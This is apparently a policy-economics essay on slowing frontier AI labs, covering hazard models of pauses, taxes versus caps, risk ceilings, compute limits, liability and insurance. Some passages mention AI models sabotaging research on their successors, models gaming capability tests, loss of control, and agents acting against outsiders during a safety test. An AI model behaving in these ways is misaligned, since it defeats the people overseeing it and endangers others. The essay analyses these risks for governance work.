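Neither the lake nor the fuel economy has anything like safety research, which might make a given level of AI capability less dangerous. The economist Li Gan includes it in a model of the period in which AI takes over AI research. Capability *F* runs from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. As set out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the hazard is

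λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × dF/dt] × e^(−*S*)

The state hazard, *h*(*F*), is the danger of having a model of capability *F* in use, and it continues for as long as the model exists. The step hazard, *k*(*F*) × dF/dt, is the danger of advancing to stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet, and it stops when progress stops. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both hazards by the same proportion, halving them with every 0.69 units.

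Tsur and Zemel's two cases closely match these terms. An unknown threshold produces a step hazard, because only going further can trigger the disaster. Random disasters produce a state hazard.

If the total hazard over the period is *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan's main scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of losing control of AI is 75 percent, so *H* is 1.386. Progress speeds up as AI improves, so three quarters of that hazard comes in roughly the last three months. Half of the total is state hazard and half is step hazard.

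The scenario also needs a figure for how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent, and calculates from this that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The 40 percent is an assumption, so it is not evidence that a pause would work.

### What a month of delay is worth

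Suppose the lab stops advancing for a short time, continues its safety research, and then resumes exactly the path it was on. The pause has one benefit and one cost:

1. Safety knowledge grows by *m* a month and protects everything that follows. If the hazard still ahead is *A*, a month's pause saves about *mA*.
2. The current model remains dangerous in the meantime. If its state hazard is *w* a month, the pause adds about *w*.

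The value of a month, in hazard avoided, is therefore

*v* = *mA* − *w*

as Gan shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper mainly about legal limits on risk and delay. The equations in the two papers give these values for the main scenario, in which *m* is 0.086:

| Month in which the pause begins | Hazard still ahead (*A*) | Saved by a month's research (*mA*) | Added by a month's waiting (*w*) | Value of the month (*v*) |
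|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | +0.117 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | +0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | +0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of pausing turns negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is dangerous to keep in use, and there is less future danger that new knowledge could reduce. If the lab has avoided catastrophe until month 17, the chance of a catastrophe in the remaining month is about 48 percent. Pausing for a month at that point raises the chance to about 54 percent.

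The month when pausing stops helping depends on what the lab does during the pause. If the lab moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, knowledge grows more than twice as fast, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers, pausing helps only until month 14.8.

People who disagree about the overall danger can still agree on these dates. If every hazard in the model were a tenth as large, *A* and *w* would both shrink tenfold and *v* would change sign in the same month. How well safety research works matters much more. If the hazards at full speed are held fixed, a pause at the start is worthwhile even if the research is only 2 percent as productive as Gan assumes. By month 15, the research must be at least 57 percent as productive for a pause to be worthwhile.

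### When slowing down adds danger

If safety research achieves nothing, *m* is zero and a month of waiting only adds *w*. Slower progress then also adds risk. The lab still takes every dangerous step, so the total step hazard is unchanged, but it spends longer at each level, so the state hazard grows. In Gan's scenario, cutting capability research from 50 percent of computing power to 7.7 percent stretches the period from 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

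Delay can add danger even when safety research works. Suppose every level of capability is equally dangerous and moving from one level to the next adds no danger. The hazard in any month then depends only on how much safety knowledge exists by that date. A 30-month project has the same hazard as an 18-month project in each of the first 18 months, and then adds 12 more months of exposure. Delay is useful when it postpones the worst dangers until people know more about controlling them, but here higher capability is no more dangerous.

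That reasoning depends on the danger ending when the project does, which Gan assumes because the final AI, if still under control, could help make its successors safe. If danger continues afterward, late safety research is more valuable. A pause at month 17 would become worthwhile once those later dangers alone carried about a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Anyone who thinks a superhuman AI would remain about as dangerous as the race to build it therefore has little reason to rely on the exact month in which *v* turns negative.

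The formula for *v* assumes that a lab resumes at its old pace. In the scenario, however, computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, so the lab could return faster than before. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points, even if safety research were useless, because the lab would later spend less time at the dangerous levels. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise that chance. Both results assume that taking a given step quickly is no more dangerous than taking it slowly. If haste causes accidents, the early pause might also add danger.

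A regulator can also add to safety knowledge without delaying new capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers doing this by taking computing power for extra safety research from customers. In the main scenario, giving up 11.5 percent of customers' services during the period, with the safety work concentrated early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Because this approach involves no delay, it avoids adding state hazard, but it still relies on the same guess about how well safety research works.

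### How far the lake resembles AI

The lake is a good model of damage that comes with little warning. Harvests keep rising and the water stays fairly clear until just before the lake turns murky. A lab's beneficial spillovers may likewise keep growing until just before a threshold. If a regulator waits for visible damage, returning activity to its earlier level may not be enough to undo it.

Open-weight models resemble the lake with *b* at 0.4, because people can keep using and copying them after the lab stops work. If only the lab can run a model, the damage may be reversible until open-weight developers catch up. AI that speeds up AI research resembles the lake's internal release, because past progress helps produce more.

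Stronger defenses against cyberattacks might let society recover from a capability that would otherwise do permanent harm, roughly as fish can restore a dead lake. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience.

Delay affects the lake and AI differently. Less phosphorus never makes the lake worse, and a clear lake with a low, steady phosphorus load can stay clear indefinitely. But holding an AI lab at a steady level of capability may expose everyone to the same hazard month after month. A rule modeled on the lake would limit capability and treat waiting as safe. This is right when the danger is crossing an unknown threshold, but wrong for a state hazard, where the risk continues for as long as the state lasts.

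When a lake flips to a murky state, its users also survive to earn money from fertilizer and to change the policy. A murky lake can therefore be a second equilibrium, and even the best choice if people care little about clean water. After human extinction, there would be no benefits to offset the loss and no regulator to correct the mistake.

Finally, ecologists have watched many lakes flip and some recover, but their estimates of the numbers in the equation still vary considerably from lake to lake. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe of the kind Gan models, so *h*, *k* and the productivity of safety research are all guesses. Near misses and tests can narrow some of these guesses, but a regulator has to decide whether to delay a lab before knowing whether *v* is positive.

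## Choosing between a tax, a cap and a risk ceiling

A regulator who decides to hold a lab back can tax capability, cap it or set a risk ceiling. A cap is a legal limit on something measurable, such as the computing power (compute) a lab uses or the score its models reach. A risk ceiling is a legal limit on the hazard that assessors think the lab creates. With perfect information, a regulator could get the same result from any of the three. In practice, the choice depends on which estimates are likely to be wrong and how much harm each mistake would do.

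### Prices and quantities

Weitzman asked in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) when a regulator should set a price and when it should set a quantity. The regulator knows the firm's costs only roughly when it decides, and it can't revise the decision for some time. The firm later learns its true costs and adjusts its output to them if it faces a price, but not if its quantity is fixed. Neither instrument gives exactly the right result, so the regulator has to judge which comes closer.

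Suppose one more unit of capability turns out to be worth θ more to a lab than the regulator expected. Under a cap, the lab stays where it is. Under a tax, it expands until its marginal profit has fallen back to the level of the tax. If marginal profit falls by *c* with each unit, the lab moves by θ/*c*. This has two effects:

1. The lab gains θ²/(2*c*) more than it pays in extra tax.
2. If marginal harm rises by *b* with each unit, everyone else loses *b*θ²/(2*c*²) more than the lab pays in extra tax.

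The tax payments cancel out, because the state receives what the lab pays. Averaging over all possible surprises gives Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a tax over a cap:

Δ = σ²(*c* − *b*) / (2*c*²)

Here σ² is the average squared surprise. A tax is better if marginal profit falls faster than marginal harm rises, and a cap is better if marginal harm rises faster.

The hypothetical lab with steadily growing damage has *c* = 1 and *b* = 6. If its marginal profit may be 1 higher or 1 lower than expected, σ² is 1 and Δ is −2.5. Under a tax of 4, the lab chooses a capability of 7 or 5 instead of 6, which on average costs society 2.5 more than a cap at 6 would. If each unit of capability did the same harm, *b* would be zero and the tax would be better by 0.5, because the lab would weigh its own up-to-date profit against the right price.

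A cap is better when damage rises steeply, because even a small overshoot does a lot of harm. Weitzman's examples include the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, and an emergency airlift that needs a certain number of planes. Ordering each airline to supply planes is wasteful, since some could do it more cheaply than others. But offering a price per flight might bring too few planes, which would be disastrous.

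The formula also shows why taxes can go badly wrong. If marginal profit hardly falls as capability rises, *c* is close to zero, and a tiny error in the tax greatly changes the capability the lab chooses. Weitzman concluded that planners who are unsure of both slopes will often prefer quantity controls because they are better at avoiding very bad mistakes.

Uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the formula as long as it is unrelated to the lab's profit, because it makes the tax and the cap worse by the same amount. With AI, harm and profit may well rise together, and a lab under a tax would then expand when it should hold back. In the growing-damage case, if each unit's harm rose by 1 whenever its value to the lab rose by 1, the cap's advantage would rise from 2.5 to 3.5.

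Taxes do better when they apply to many firms with unrelated costs, because the firms that can cut back cheaply then make most of the cuts. Frontier labs are few and use similar chips and methods, so a regulator that misjudges one lab's costs will probably misjudge the others' in the same way. Weitzman shows that if firms' costs move together perfectly, this advantage disappears and the formula for a single firm applies.

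### The invented lab with uncertain profit

The lab whose damage levels off shows the case for a cap more sharply. Its best capability is 5, just below the range in which the threshold may lie. Suppose again that its marginal profit is 1 higher or 1 lower than expected, with equal chance. The best capability is 5 either way, because the harm beyond that point is so steep. The table gives the welfare that society loses compared with that best result:

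| Lab's marginal profit | Tax of 5 | Tax of 6 | Cap at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 higher than expected | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 lower than expected | 6.5 | 14 | 0 |
| Average | 9.5 | 7 | 0 |

A tax of 5 would be right if the regulator's estimate of profit were exact. If profit is higher than estimated, the lab goes to capability level 6 and has an even chance of crossing the threshold. If profit is lower, the lab stops at level 4 and society gives up useful capability. The best single tax is 6, which keeps the more profitable lab at level 5 but pushes the less profitable one down to level 3. A cap at level 5 gives the right result in both cases, because the lab would otherwise go further in both.

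Kaplow and Shavell's charge for the whole external effect would also cause no welfare loss here, but the regulator would have to estimate that effect at every capability level the lab might choose. To set the cap, the regulator needs to know only the capability level at which the danger begins.

Weitzman's formula uses only the slopes near one peak, so it cannot help a regulator choose between the two, and the regulator has to make that choice before using it. At a capability of 12, where the damage has leveled off, *b* is zero and the formula favors a price, in this case a subsidy of 2. That is the right way to run the lab at that capability, but the lab should not be there. Weitzman assumes such cases don't arise, and adds in a footnote that without the usual convexity there may be no price that leads firms to certain outputs.

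### How a cap goes wrong

Setting a cap at the wrong level also causes significant losses. If the regulator mistakenly sets it at 6, the loss is 13.5, whether profit is as expected or varies as above. If it sets the cap at 4, the loss is 7.5. Even when the danger is as expected, a cap does better than the best tax only if it is between about 4.1 and 5.5.

Suppose the regulator wrongly believes the threshold lies between 6 and 8. It would set either a cap at 6, which loses 13.5, or a tax of 5, which loses 9.5 on average. The tax loses less because the less profitable lab stops at 4 and never reaches the danger. A cap removes the uncertainty about the lab's profit but leaves society fully exposed to a mistake about the threshold.

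Like a tax that is too low, a cap that is too loose can be worse than none. Any cap between about 6.3 and 10 leaves welfare below its unregulated level of 30, because the lab still does much or all of the damage while giving up some of the benefits. If the danger has a threshold and then levels off, a lax cap is therefore a poor compromise between a strict cap and no cap, though it may look reasonable in politics.

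A limit on training compute loosens over time even if no one changes it. Suppose one more unit of capability takes four times as much compute, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year. A compute limit that holds the lab at a capability of 5 today will let it reach 5.5 next year and 6 the year after. The loss grows from zero today to 6.6 and then to 13.5. To keep the lab at 5, the regulator would have to halve the limit every year.

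Some proposals would raise the compute threshold over time instead of lowering it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for extra scrutiny, which should rise so that it covers only a few frontier systems. That makes sense if the aim is to spare smaller companies the paperwork. But if a regulator used the same threshold to cap danger, the cap would loosen both because the law raised it and because better methods allowed more capable systems to be built with the same amount of compute.

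A tax on compute weakens in the same way. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing tokens instead, and points out that a company that halves the compute behind 1,000 tokens of output would halve its compute tax, even though the output replaces as much work as before. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable limits on AI compute to encourage efficiency. Greater efficiency may save electricity, but it also lets a lab get more capability out of each permit, so the scheme would be a weak defense against catastrophe.

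Labs can also get around a compute cap by moving work outside the rule's scope. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests counting all the compute used to develop and run a model, including the initial training run. This closes the gap but is more intrusive, since the regulator has to learn what a company is using its chips for. Regulators could also limit how many chips can work together. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that researchers have made training across separate sites far less dependent on fast connections, and that a developer could split one large run into smaller tasks that each obey the limit.

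A cap on tested capability avoids this drift but depends on tests that labs and models may be able to game. It can be more practical than a tax because, as Weitzman notes, checking whether a firm has passed a given level is sometimes much cheaper than measuring its exact level. A regulator who can make only the cheaper check can hardly tax each unit of capability.

### Charges, permits and standards together

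Baumol and Oates combined the two approaches by using a tax to reach a fixed standard. They argued mainly that this would cost less than direct controls. Suppose a city wants to halve its sulfur dioxide emissions, and factory A can cut a ton for a tenth of what it costs factory B. Ordering each to cut by half would waste money. If the city instead raises a uniform tax until total emissions have halved, factory A does most of the cutting, and no one has to calculate its quota. In one case they cite, uniform charges would have met a water-quality target for about half the cost of direct controls.

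This saving depends on having a total to divide among labs, but dangerous capability doesn't add up across labs. Two labs at 2.5 are less dangerous than one lab at 5. If two labs each had tradable permits for 5 units, one might buy 2 from the other and move to 7. The total would still be 10, but the buyer would have crossed the threshold. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* makes the more general point that fixed limits can be better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Capability caps should therefore apply to each lab separately, even if trading makes sense for electricity or carbon.

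Baumol and Oates recommended standards only where welfare falls steeply and steadily as the harmful activity grows, and warned that meeting a standard may otherwise reduce welfare. They also suggested tightening a standard whenever the benefit appeared to exceed the cost, and noted that this would lead to the ideal result if welfare had only one peak. In the invented lab's case it has two, so small revisions could lead to the lower one.

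Raising a tax until the lab meets the standard also takes time. If the regulator starts with a tax of 5 and the lab is more profitable than expected, the regulator will find the lab's capability at 6 and raise the tax to 6. By then, the lab may already have crossed the threshold. The delay is tolerable if the damage ends when capability comes down, but if the damage is permanent, raising the tax afterwards is useless.

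Four years later, the same two economists addressed this problem in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy* (Oates and Baumol, 1975). They argued that taxes are unreliable near a danger point because nobody knows exactly how much, or how quickly, polluters will respond. They proposed combining a tax for normal conditions with a hard limit. In their main example, city air, a tax high enough to keep the air safe in the worst possible weather would force needless cuts on ordinary days. A lower tax, plus emergency limits on driving and burning waste when the wind drops, may cost much less. For pollutants that build up and never break down, such as DDT, they thought a ban was usually the right choice.

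A similar arrangement for AI would combine charges for ordinary harms with the power to stop a model as soon as tests or an incident revealed a serious danger. That power has to exist in advance, since no legislature could pass a law in the days after a dangerous model finished training. The case for a ban is strongest when it comes to releasing a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can take them back once they are released.

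Hard limits give a company no reason to do better than the law requires. Oates and Baumol mention a polluter that could cut emissions below its limit at almost no cost but has no incentive to do so. A charge on its remaining emissions would provide that incentive.

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, offer a more exact way to mix the instruments. Firms hold tradable permits, pay a penalty for each unit of pollution above their permits, and receive a smaller payment for each permit they leave unused. They can therefore pay the penalty if cutting pollution turns out to be very expensive, and cut further than the permits require if it is cheap. The regulator can set the two rates to approximate damage that rises slowly at low levels of pollution and steeply at high ones.

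For the hypothetical lab, the regulator could issue permits for 5 units and charge 18 for each additional unit, equal to its net harm to others. The lab would stay at 5 under both profit estimates. If a sixth unit turned out to be worth 25 to the lab, it would pay the 18 and proceed, for an expected gain to society of 7 that a fixed cap would have blocked. The regulator should pay nothing for unused permits, however, because the first five units benefit other firms, and paying the lab to stay below 5 would discourage that progress.

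Whether to allow such an exception depends on how much the regulator trusts its estimate of the harm. The penalty works as a safety valve when the regulator can price the loss, but when the possible loss is extinction, it would let a company buy the right to risk everyone's life at a price that might be far too low. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton, 2010) also notes that governments rarely use the more inventive schemes economists have designed for this problem.

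Taxes have political and administrative advantages that Weitzman's formula leaves out. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass tax measures with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other laws usually need a larger majority in the Senate. Governments also already know how to collect and audit taxes. A modest tax on AI companies could pay for the inspectors that a cap or a risk ceiling needs, even if the tax itself did little to slow a lab. Faivre and Cen see taxes as a complement to other rules.

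### Four options for slowing a frontier lab

By August 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, which means deliberately holding it to a slower or safer speed. A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responded with four options for American labs. The group called the options tentative and said it had spent most of a week on them.

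| Option | Example | What auditors would check | A weakness the group names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains new models | Labs can prepare training data for later |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for published safety work | Where compute goes and what labs publish | Gains most of its time at low capability levels |
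| Limit on models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least 9 months earlier | Whether a model's work counts as AI research | Exceptions for safety work may invite gaming |
| Monthly risk limit | Less than 1 percent existential risk per company | Assessors' estimates of future risk | Depends on judgment and invites pressure |

The group would start with the pause as a stopgap and work toward the risk limit, which it considers the best option if the government carries it out well. It would use either the minimum shares or the limit on research models, but not both. All four are limits on quantities. The group lists taxes and subsidies as possible ways to influence labs, but none of its main proposals uses them.

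The minimum shares would leave 5 percent of compute for making models more capable. Labs could try to get around this by having an outside company generate training data, so they would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customers' data. The safety share is harder to enforce, because most research makes models both safer and more capable, and a regulator could not easily tell safety work from capability work. The group would therefore require labs to publish the research they do with this share, so that a lab that used it to improve capability would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

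Publishing private research lets others benefit from it, a spillover that a government might otherwise have to subsidize. But a lab may keep its best code out of experiments it has to publish, which would make its safety research less relevant to its best models. The group therefore suggests starting with a 5 percent share, small enough that little would be lost if labs spent it all on capability, and raising it to 25 percent once the rules work.

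The limit on research models has more effect the faster AI speeds up research, so people who doubt that a sudden acceleration is coming can accept it without giving up much. The limit would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research on its successor. Under it, the public would often get a new model before the lab's own researchers could use it.

The monthly risk limit is the only option that rewards a lab for becoming safer as well as for slowing down. A lab could keep advancing by using a safer but less efficient design, monitoring its models closely, or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. Several assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the risk for an upcoming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

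The 1 percent figure comes from a rough calculation. The group starts from the estimate behind Gan's scenario, a 75 percent risk over 18 months at full speed, and thinks assessors and a limit could reduce this to about 40 percent without losing the lead to China. Divided among three companies, that is roughly 1 percent per company per month. The group calls its own limit "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

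Even that limit does not fix the total risk, which also depends on how long development takes. Three companies that each run a 1 percent risk per month reach a total risk of about 42 percent in 18 months. If the rule slows development by a year, they reach about 60 percent in 30 months. To keep the total near 40 percent over 30 months, each company would have to average less than 0.6 percent per month. A government that cares about the total risk should limit it directly, or at least lower the monthly limit when development takes longer than planned.

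The group warns that companies would press assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are harder to abuse, because they apply equally to everyone and a false report is easier to prove. A monthly limit also gives labs little reason to fund safety research whose benefits come much later, and it may not account for the danger that rivals will steal or copy a model. A badly run scheme could displace simpler rules that are harder to game. The scheme also needs numerical estimates, and one existing risk report by METR, which had access to several companies, gave none.

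Combining these instruments could address some of their weaknesses. Minimum compute shares could remain as a backstop while assessors gain experience, and a charge on the remaining hazard would give a company whose hazard is 0.9 percent a month some reason to reduce it to 0.3 percent. The charge would depend on the same doubtful estimates as the limit, but a moderate error in the charge would matter less because the limit would still apply.

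### Promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline

Under a pause or a fixed compute share, the regulator knows roughly how long the delay will be but not how much it will reduce the risk. A risk ceiling keeps the hazard below a known level, but the delay depends on how quickly safety research succeeds. Gan compares this with Weitzman's choice between prices and quantities, since each rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain.

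The delay matters because rivals could catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. Gan therefore asks when a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling and a delay of no more than 12 months at any stage of development. That depends on how productive safety research is.

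The scenario, including its guess about that productivity, is the one used earlier to value a month of delay. Its ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Gan's first test works as follows:

1. Without any safety knowledge, keeping the final model in use would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times.
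2. If the lab devoted all its compute to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity. Meeting the ceiling therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
3. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows another 12, so the lab has 30 months.
4. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or about 57 percent, as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

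In general, productivity as a share of the assumed figure must be at least

ln(*h*/*r*) / [*g*(*T* + *L*)]

where *h* is the final model's hazard without protection, *r* is the ceiling, *g* is the fastest possible monthly growth in safety knowledge at the assumed productivity, *T* is the full-speed development time and *L* is the permitted delay. A stricter ceiling raises the requirement and a longer deadline lowers it.

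Passing this test isn't enough, because a lab that puts all its compute into safety never builds the final model. Gan's second result is a policy in which the lab spends the first 12 months only on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Compute quadruples during that year, so the lab can follow that path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. If it puts the rest into safety, it keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would succeed.

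Under this policy, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of the lab's services over five years. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at the lowest safety-research productivity for which the policy works, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, a version with smaller losses for customers would be enough. The lab would spend 7.5 months on safety and then divide its compute, with 21 percent for capability, 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers. Customers would lose 4 percent of the value of the services over five years, but still about half of their value over the first two years.

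Early safety research also has to remain useful for later models. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete as capability grows, the 12-month policy fails even at the assumed productivity, and timing matters more. In a separate comparison of 12-month pauses, Gan finds that starting at once is best when safety research is equally productive throughout. If it becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best start is month 9.2, and the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45. This partly supports the AI Futures Project's view that time is more valuable late in development, when better models can help with safety research. But waiting can let risk exceed a ceiling before the pause begins.

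The 57 and 69 percent limits hold even if the 75 percent figure is wrong, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the danger. With a fixed ceiling, a smaller danger would make both promises easier to keep.

Gan also compares the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting each rule to use the year of permitted delay. The settings therefore differ somewhat from the AI Futures Project's examples. The changes are in percentage points:

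| Rule | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | −71 | −15 |
| 12-month pause with extra safety research | −68 | −21 |
| Limit on models used for AI research | −36 | +12 |
| Risk ceiling | −74 | +24 |

The risk ceiling has both the best and the worst results, which is a reason to prefer minimum shares or an early pause until there is better evidence about safety research. This holds even though a ceiling comes closer to what the regulator cares about. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares also raise the risk, as the earlier calculation showed. The limit on research models then raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows the lab most when the lab's models are most dangerous.

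A law that includes both a ceiling and a deadline should specify which one takes priority if the lab cannot meet both. Extending the deadline isn't always safer. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, a lab that slows down to stay under the ceiling finishes so late that the total chance of catastrophe is 6.6 percentage points higher than at full speed.

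## Making labs pay for losses: liability, insurance and deposits

A tax, a cap and a risk ceiling all require a regulator to judge the danger in advance. Under liability, a lab pays only after its model does damage, when a court orders it to cover the whole loss. It owes nothing while its effect on others is good, so nobody has to predict the threshold at which that effect turns harmful.

Liability also avoids the problem with the marginal tax. When the invented lab's damage levels off at $40 billion a year, the marginal tax at level 10 is zero, but a court would charge the lab for the full $40 billion. The lab would then keep $10 billion a year at level 10 and $37.5 billion at level 5, so it would choose level 5, which is best for society. Kaplow and Shavell's charge for the whole effect gives the same result, but only if the regulator can draw up a schedule of expected damage.

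Liability still depends on an estimate of the danger, and the lab makes that estimate. If the lab thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that level 10 will do the damage, it expects to pay 10 to gain 12.5, so it goes ahead.

Liability also does not reward the lab for helping other firms. In the case where damage keeps growing, a fully liable lab stops at about 5.7 instead of 6, though society loses only about 0.3 as a result.

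The liability has to be strict, meaning that victims need not prove carelessness. Under negligence law, a lab pays only if it took too little care. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), courts in practice mostly judge this by comparing a defendant with the rest of its industry. If every lab goes to level 10 with the same precautions, none of them looks negligent. The liability clauses in bills now before Congress need checking to see whether they impose strict liability.

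### How much a lab must be able to pay

A court cannot collect more than a company has. Suppose it can collect at most *A* from the invented lab, which may have spent its profits on chips or paid them to shareholders. The lab is judgment-proof for any damage above *A*, and its choice works out as follows:

1. At level 5, the lab does no damage and earns 37.5.
2. Above level 7, it is certain to do the damage, so it might as well go to its most profitable level, 10. There it earns 50 and pays *A*.
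3. It stays at 5 only if 37.5 is more than 50 − *A*, so *A* must exceed 12.5.

Stopping between 5 and 7 is no better for the lab. With *A* at 12.5, each unit in that range adds 6.25 to the expected bill but less than 5 to profit. The size of the loss makes no difference, because a lab that can pay only 12 pays 12 whether the damage is 40 or 4,000.

If the lab also receives a subsidy of 2 per unit for its benefits to other firms, its profit and subsidy total 47.5 at level 5. Its best level beyond the threshold becomes 12, where a profit of 48 and a subsidy of 24 give it 72 before damages. To keep the lab at level 5, *A* must exceed 72 − 47.5 = 24.5.

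The subsidy almost doubles the security needed because it pays the lab 10 at the safe level and 24 at the dangerous one. A government that rewards a lab's early benefits should therefore demand more security at the same time. It could instead stop paying for units beyond 5, which would bring the security needed back to 12.5, but it would have to know where the danger begins.

Passing the threshold makes the damage certain in this example. A real catastrophe would more likely be rare and very large. The next table keeps the expected loss beyond the threshold at 40 a year and changes only the odds (sums are in billions of dollars):

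| Yearly chance of the loss | Size of the loss | *A* needed without a subsidy | *A* needed with a subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| 10% | 400 | 125 | 245 |
| 1% | 4,000 | 1,250 | 2,450 |

Whatever the odds, the lab has to be able to pay about 31 percent of the loss without the subsidy and 61 percent with it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October 2026. That would just cover the $125 billion in the middle row and about a tenth of the $1,250 billion in the row below it. Anthropic had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so in a bankruptcy its suppliers might compete with victims for the money.

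A company bankrupted by damages also loses its future profits, so it stands to lose more than a court can collect. Alphabet and Microsoft are worth trillions of dollars, which gives their owners a strong reason to take care even in the bottom row. A start-up that expects to fail unless it leads has less reason to do so. Trout cites a model in which firms that mainly fear ruin from damages may take too much care, while firms that mainly fear ruin from poor profits take too little.

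### When nobody is left to sue

Human extinction would reduce *A* to zero, however rich the lab was. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No court would hear a claim for an existential catastrophe. A lab's owners would lose their own lives and wealth, which gives them some reason for caution, but their loss is a tiny share of the total.

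Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters where compensation would not be feasible. He proposes that courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, in smaller cases that they can still hear, so that the lab pays for the catastrophe it risked as well as the harm it did.

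An invented case gives an idea of the sums. A model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and a 1-in-10 chance of causing a related accident that does $1 billion of damage. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 billion. Since the accident happens only one time in ten, the punitive damages for it have to be $100 billion. In general, they equal

(chance of catastrophe × loss) / chance of the smaller accident

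If the accident were half as likely, the award would have to be $200 billion, more than Anthropic had on hand. Near misses therefore help only if they are common enough that the lab can afford the award.

The law is another obstacle. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. The award considered here is 100 times the compensation. In a forum post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that current law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, and he wants to change both.

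A lab might also prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Halving the chance of the $1 billion accident would halve the lab's expected punitive damages, from $10 billion to $5 billion, even if catastrophe remained just as likely. Weil concedes this in a reply to a comment on the post. He proposes giving heavy weight to how closely each kind of accident is tied to the uninsurable risk, so that the largest awards are for harms that a lab can reduce only by reducing that risk too. But a court would have to judge that connection before any such catastrophe had happened.

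In July 2026, agents acted against outsiders during a test at AISI with some safeguards off. A liability case over such an incident could be hard to decide, because a court would have to determine whether the developer or the tester should pay, and how much the incident added to the evidence of a wider danger. Labs facing a possible $100 billion bill would also have a strong reason to hide incidents, so the scheme would need a legal duty to report them.

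In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disputes the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that liability mainly fills gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil's case is strong for accidents that a lab can pay for, since liability makes labs use what they know about their own models. For extinction, the gap-filler view looks stronger, because a court setting punitive damages needs the same estimates as a regulator setting a tax but can use them only after something has gone wrong. The court's one advantage is that a real accident may reveal dangers that tests missed.

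### What compulsory insurance changes

Weil's framework also includes compulsory insurance. A notice for one of his talks (Harvard College, 2026) describes coverage requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, alongside strict liability and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

Insurance provides money for victims, but it can make the insured lab safer or more reckless. Suppose the invented lab, with no subsidy, can pay 15 from its own funds, which is enough to keep it at level 5. It then buys 30 of coverage that pays out first, at a premium that is the same for every level of capability. If the lab causes 40 of damage, it pays only the last 10. This is less than the 12.5 it gains, so it moves to level 10.

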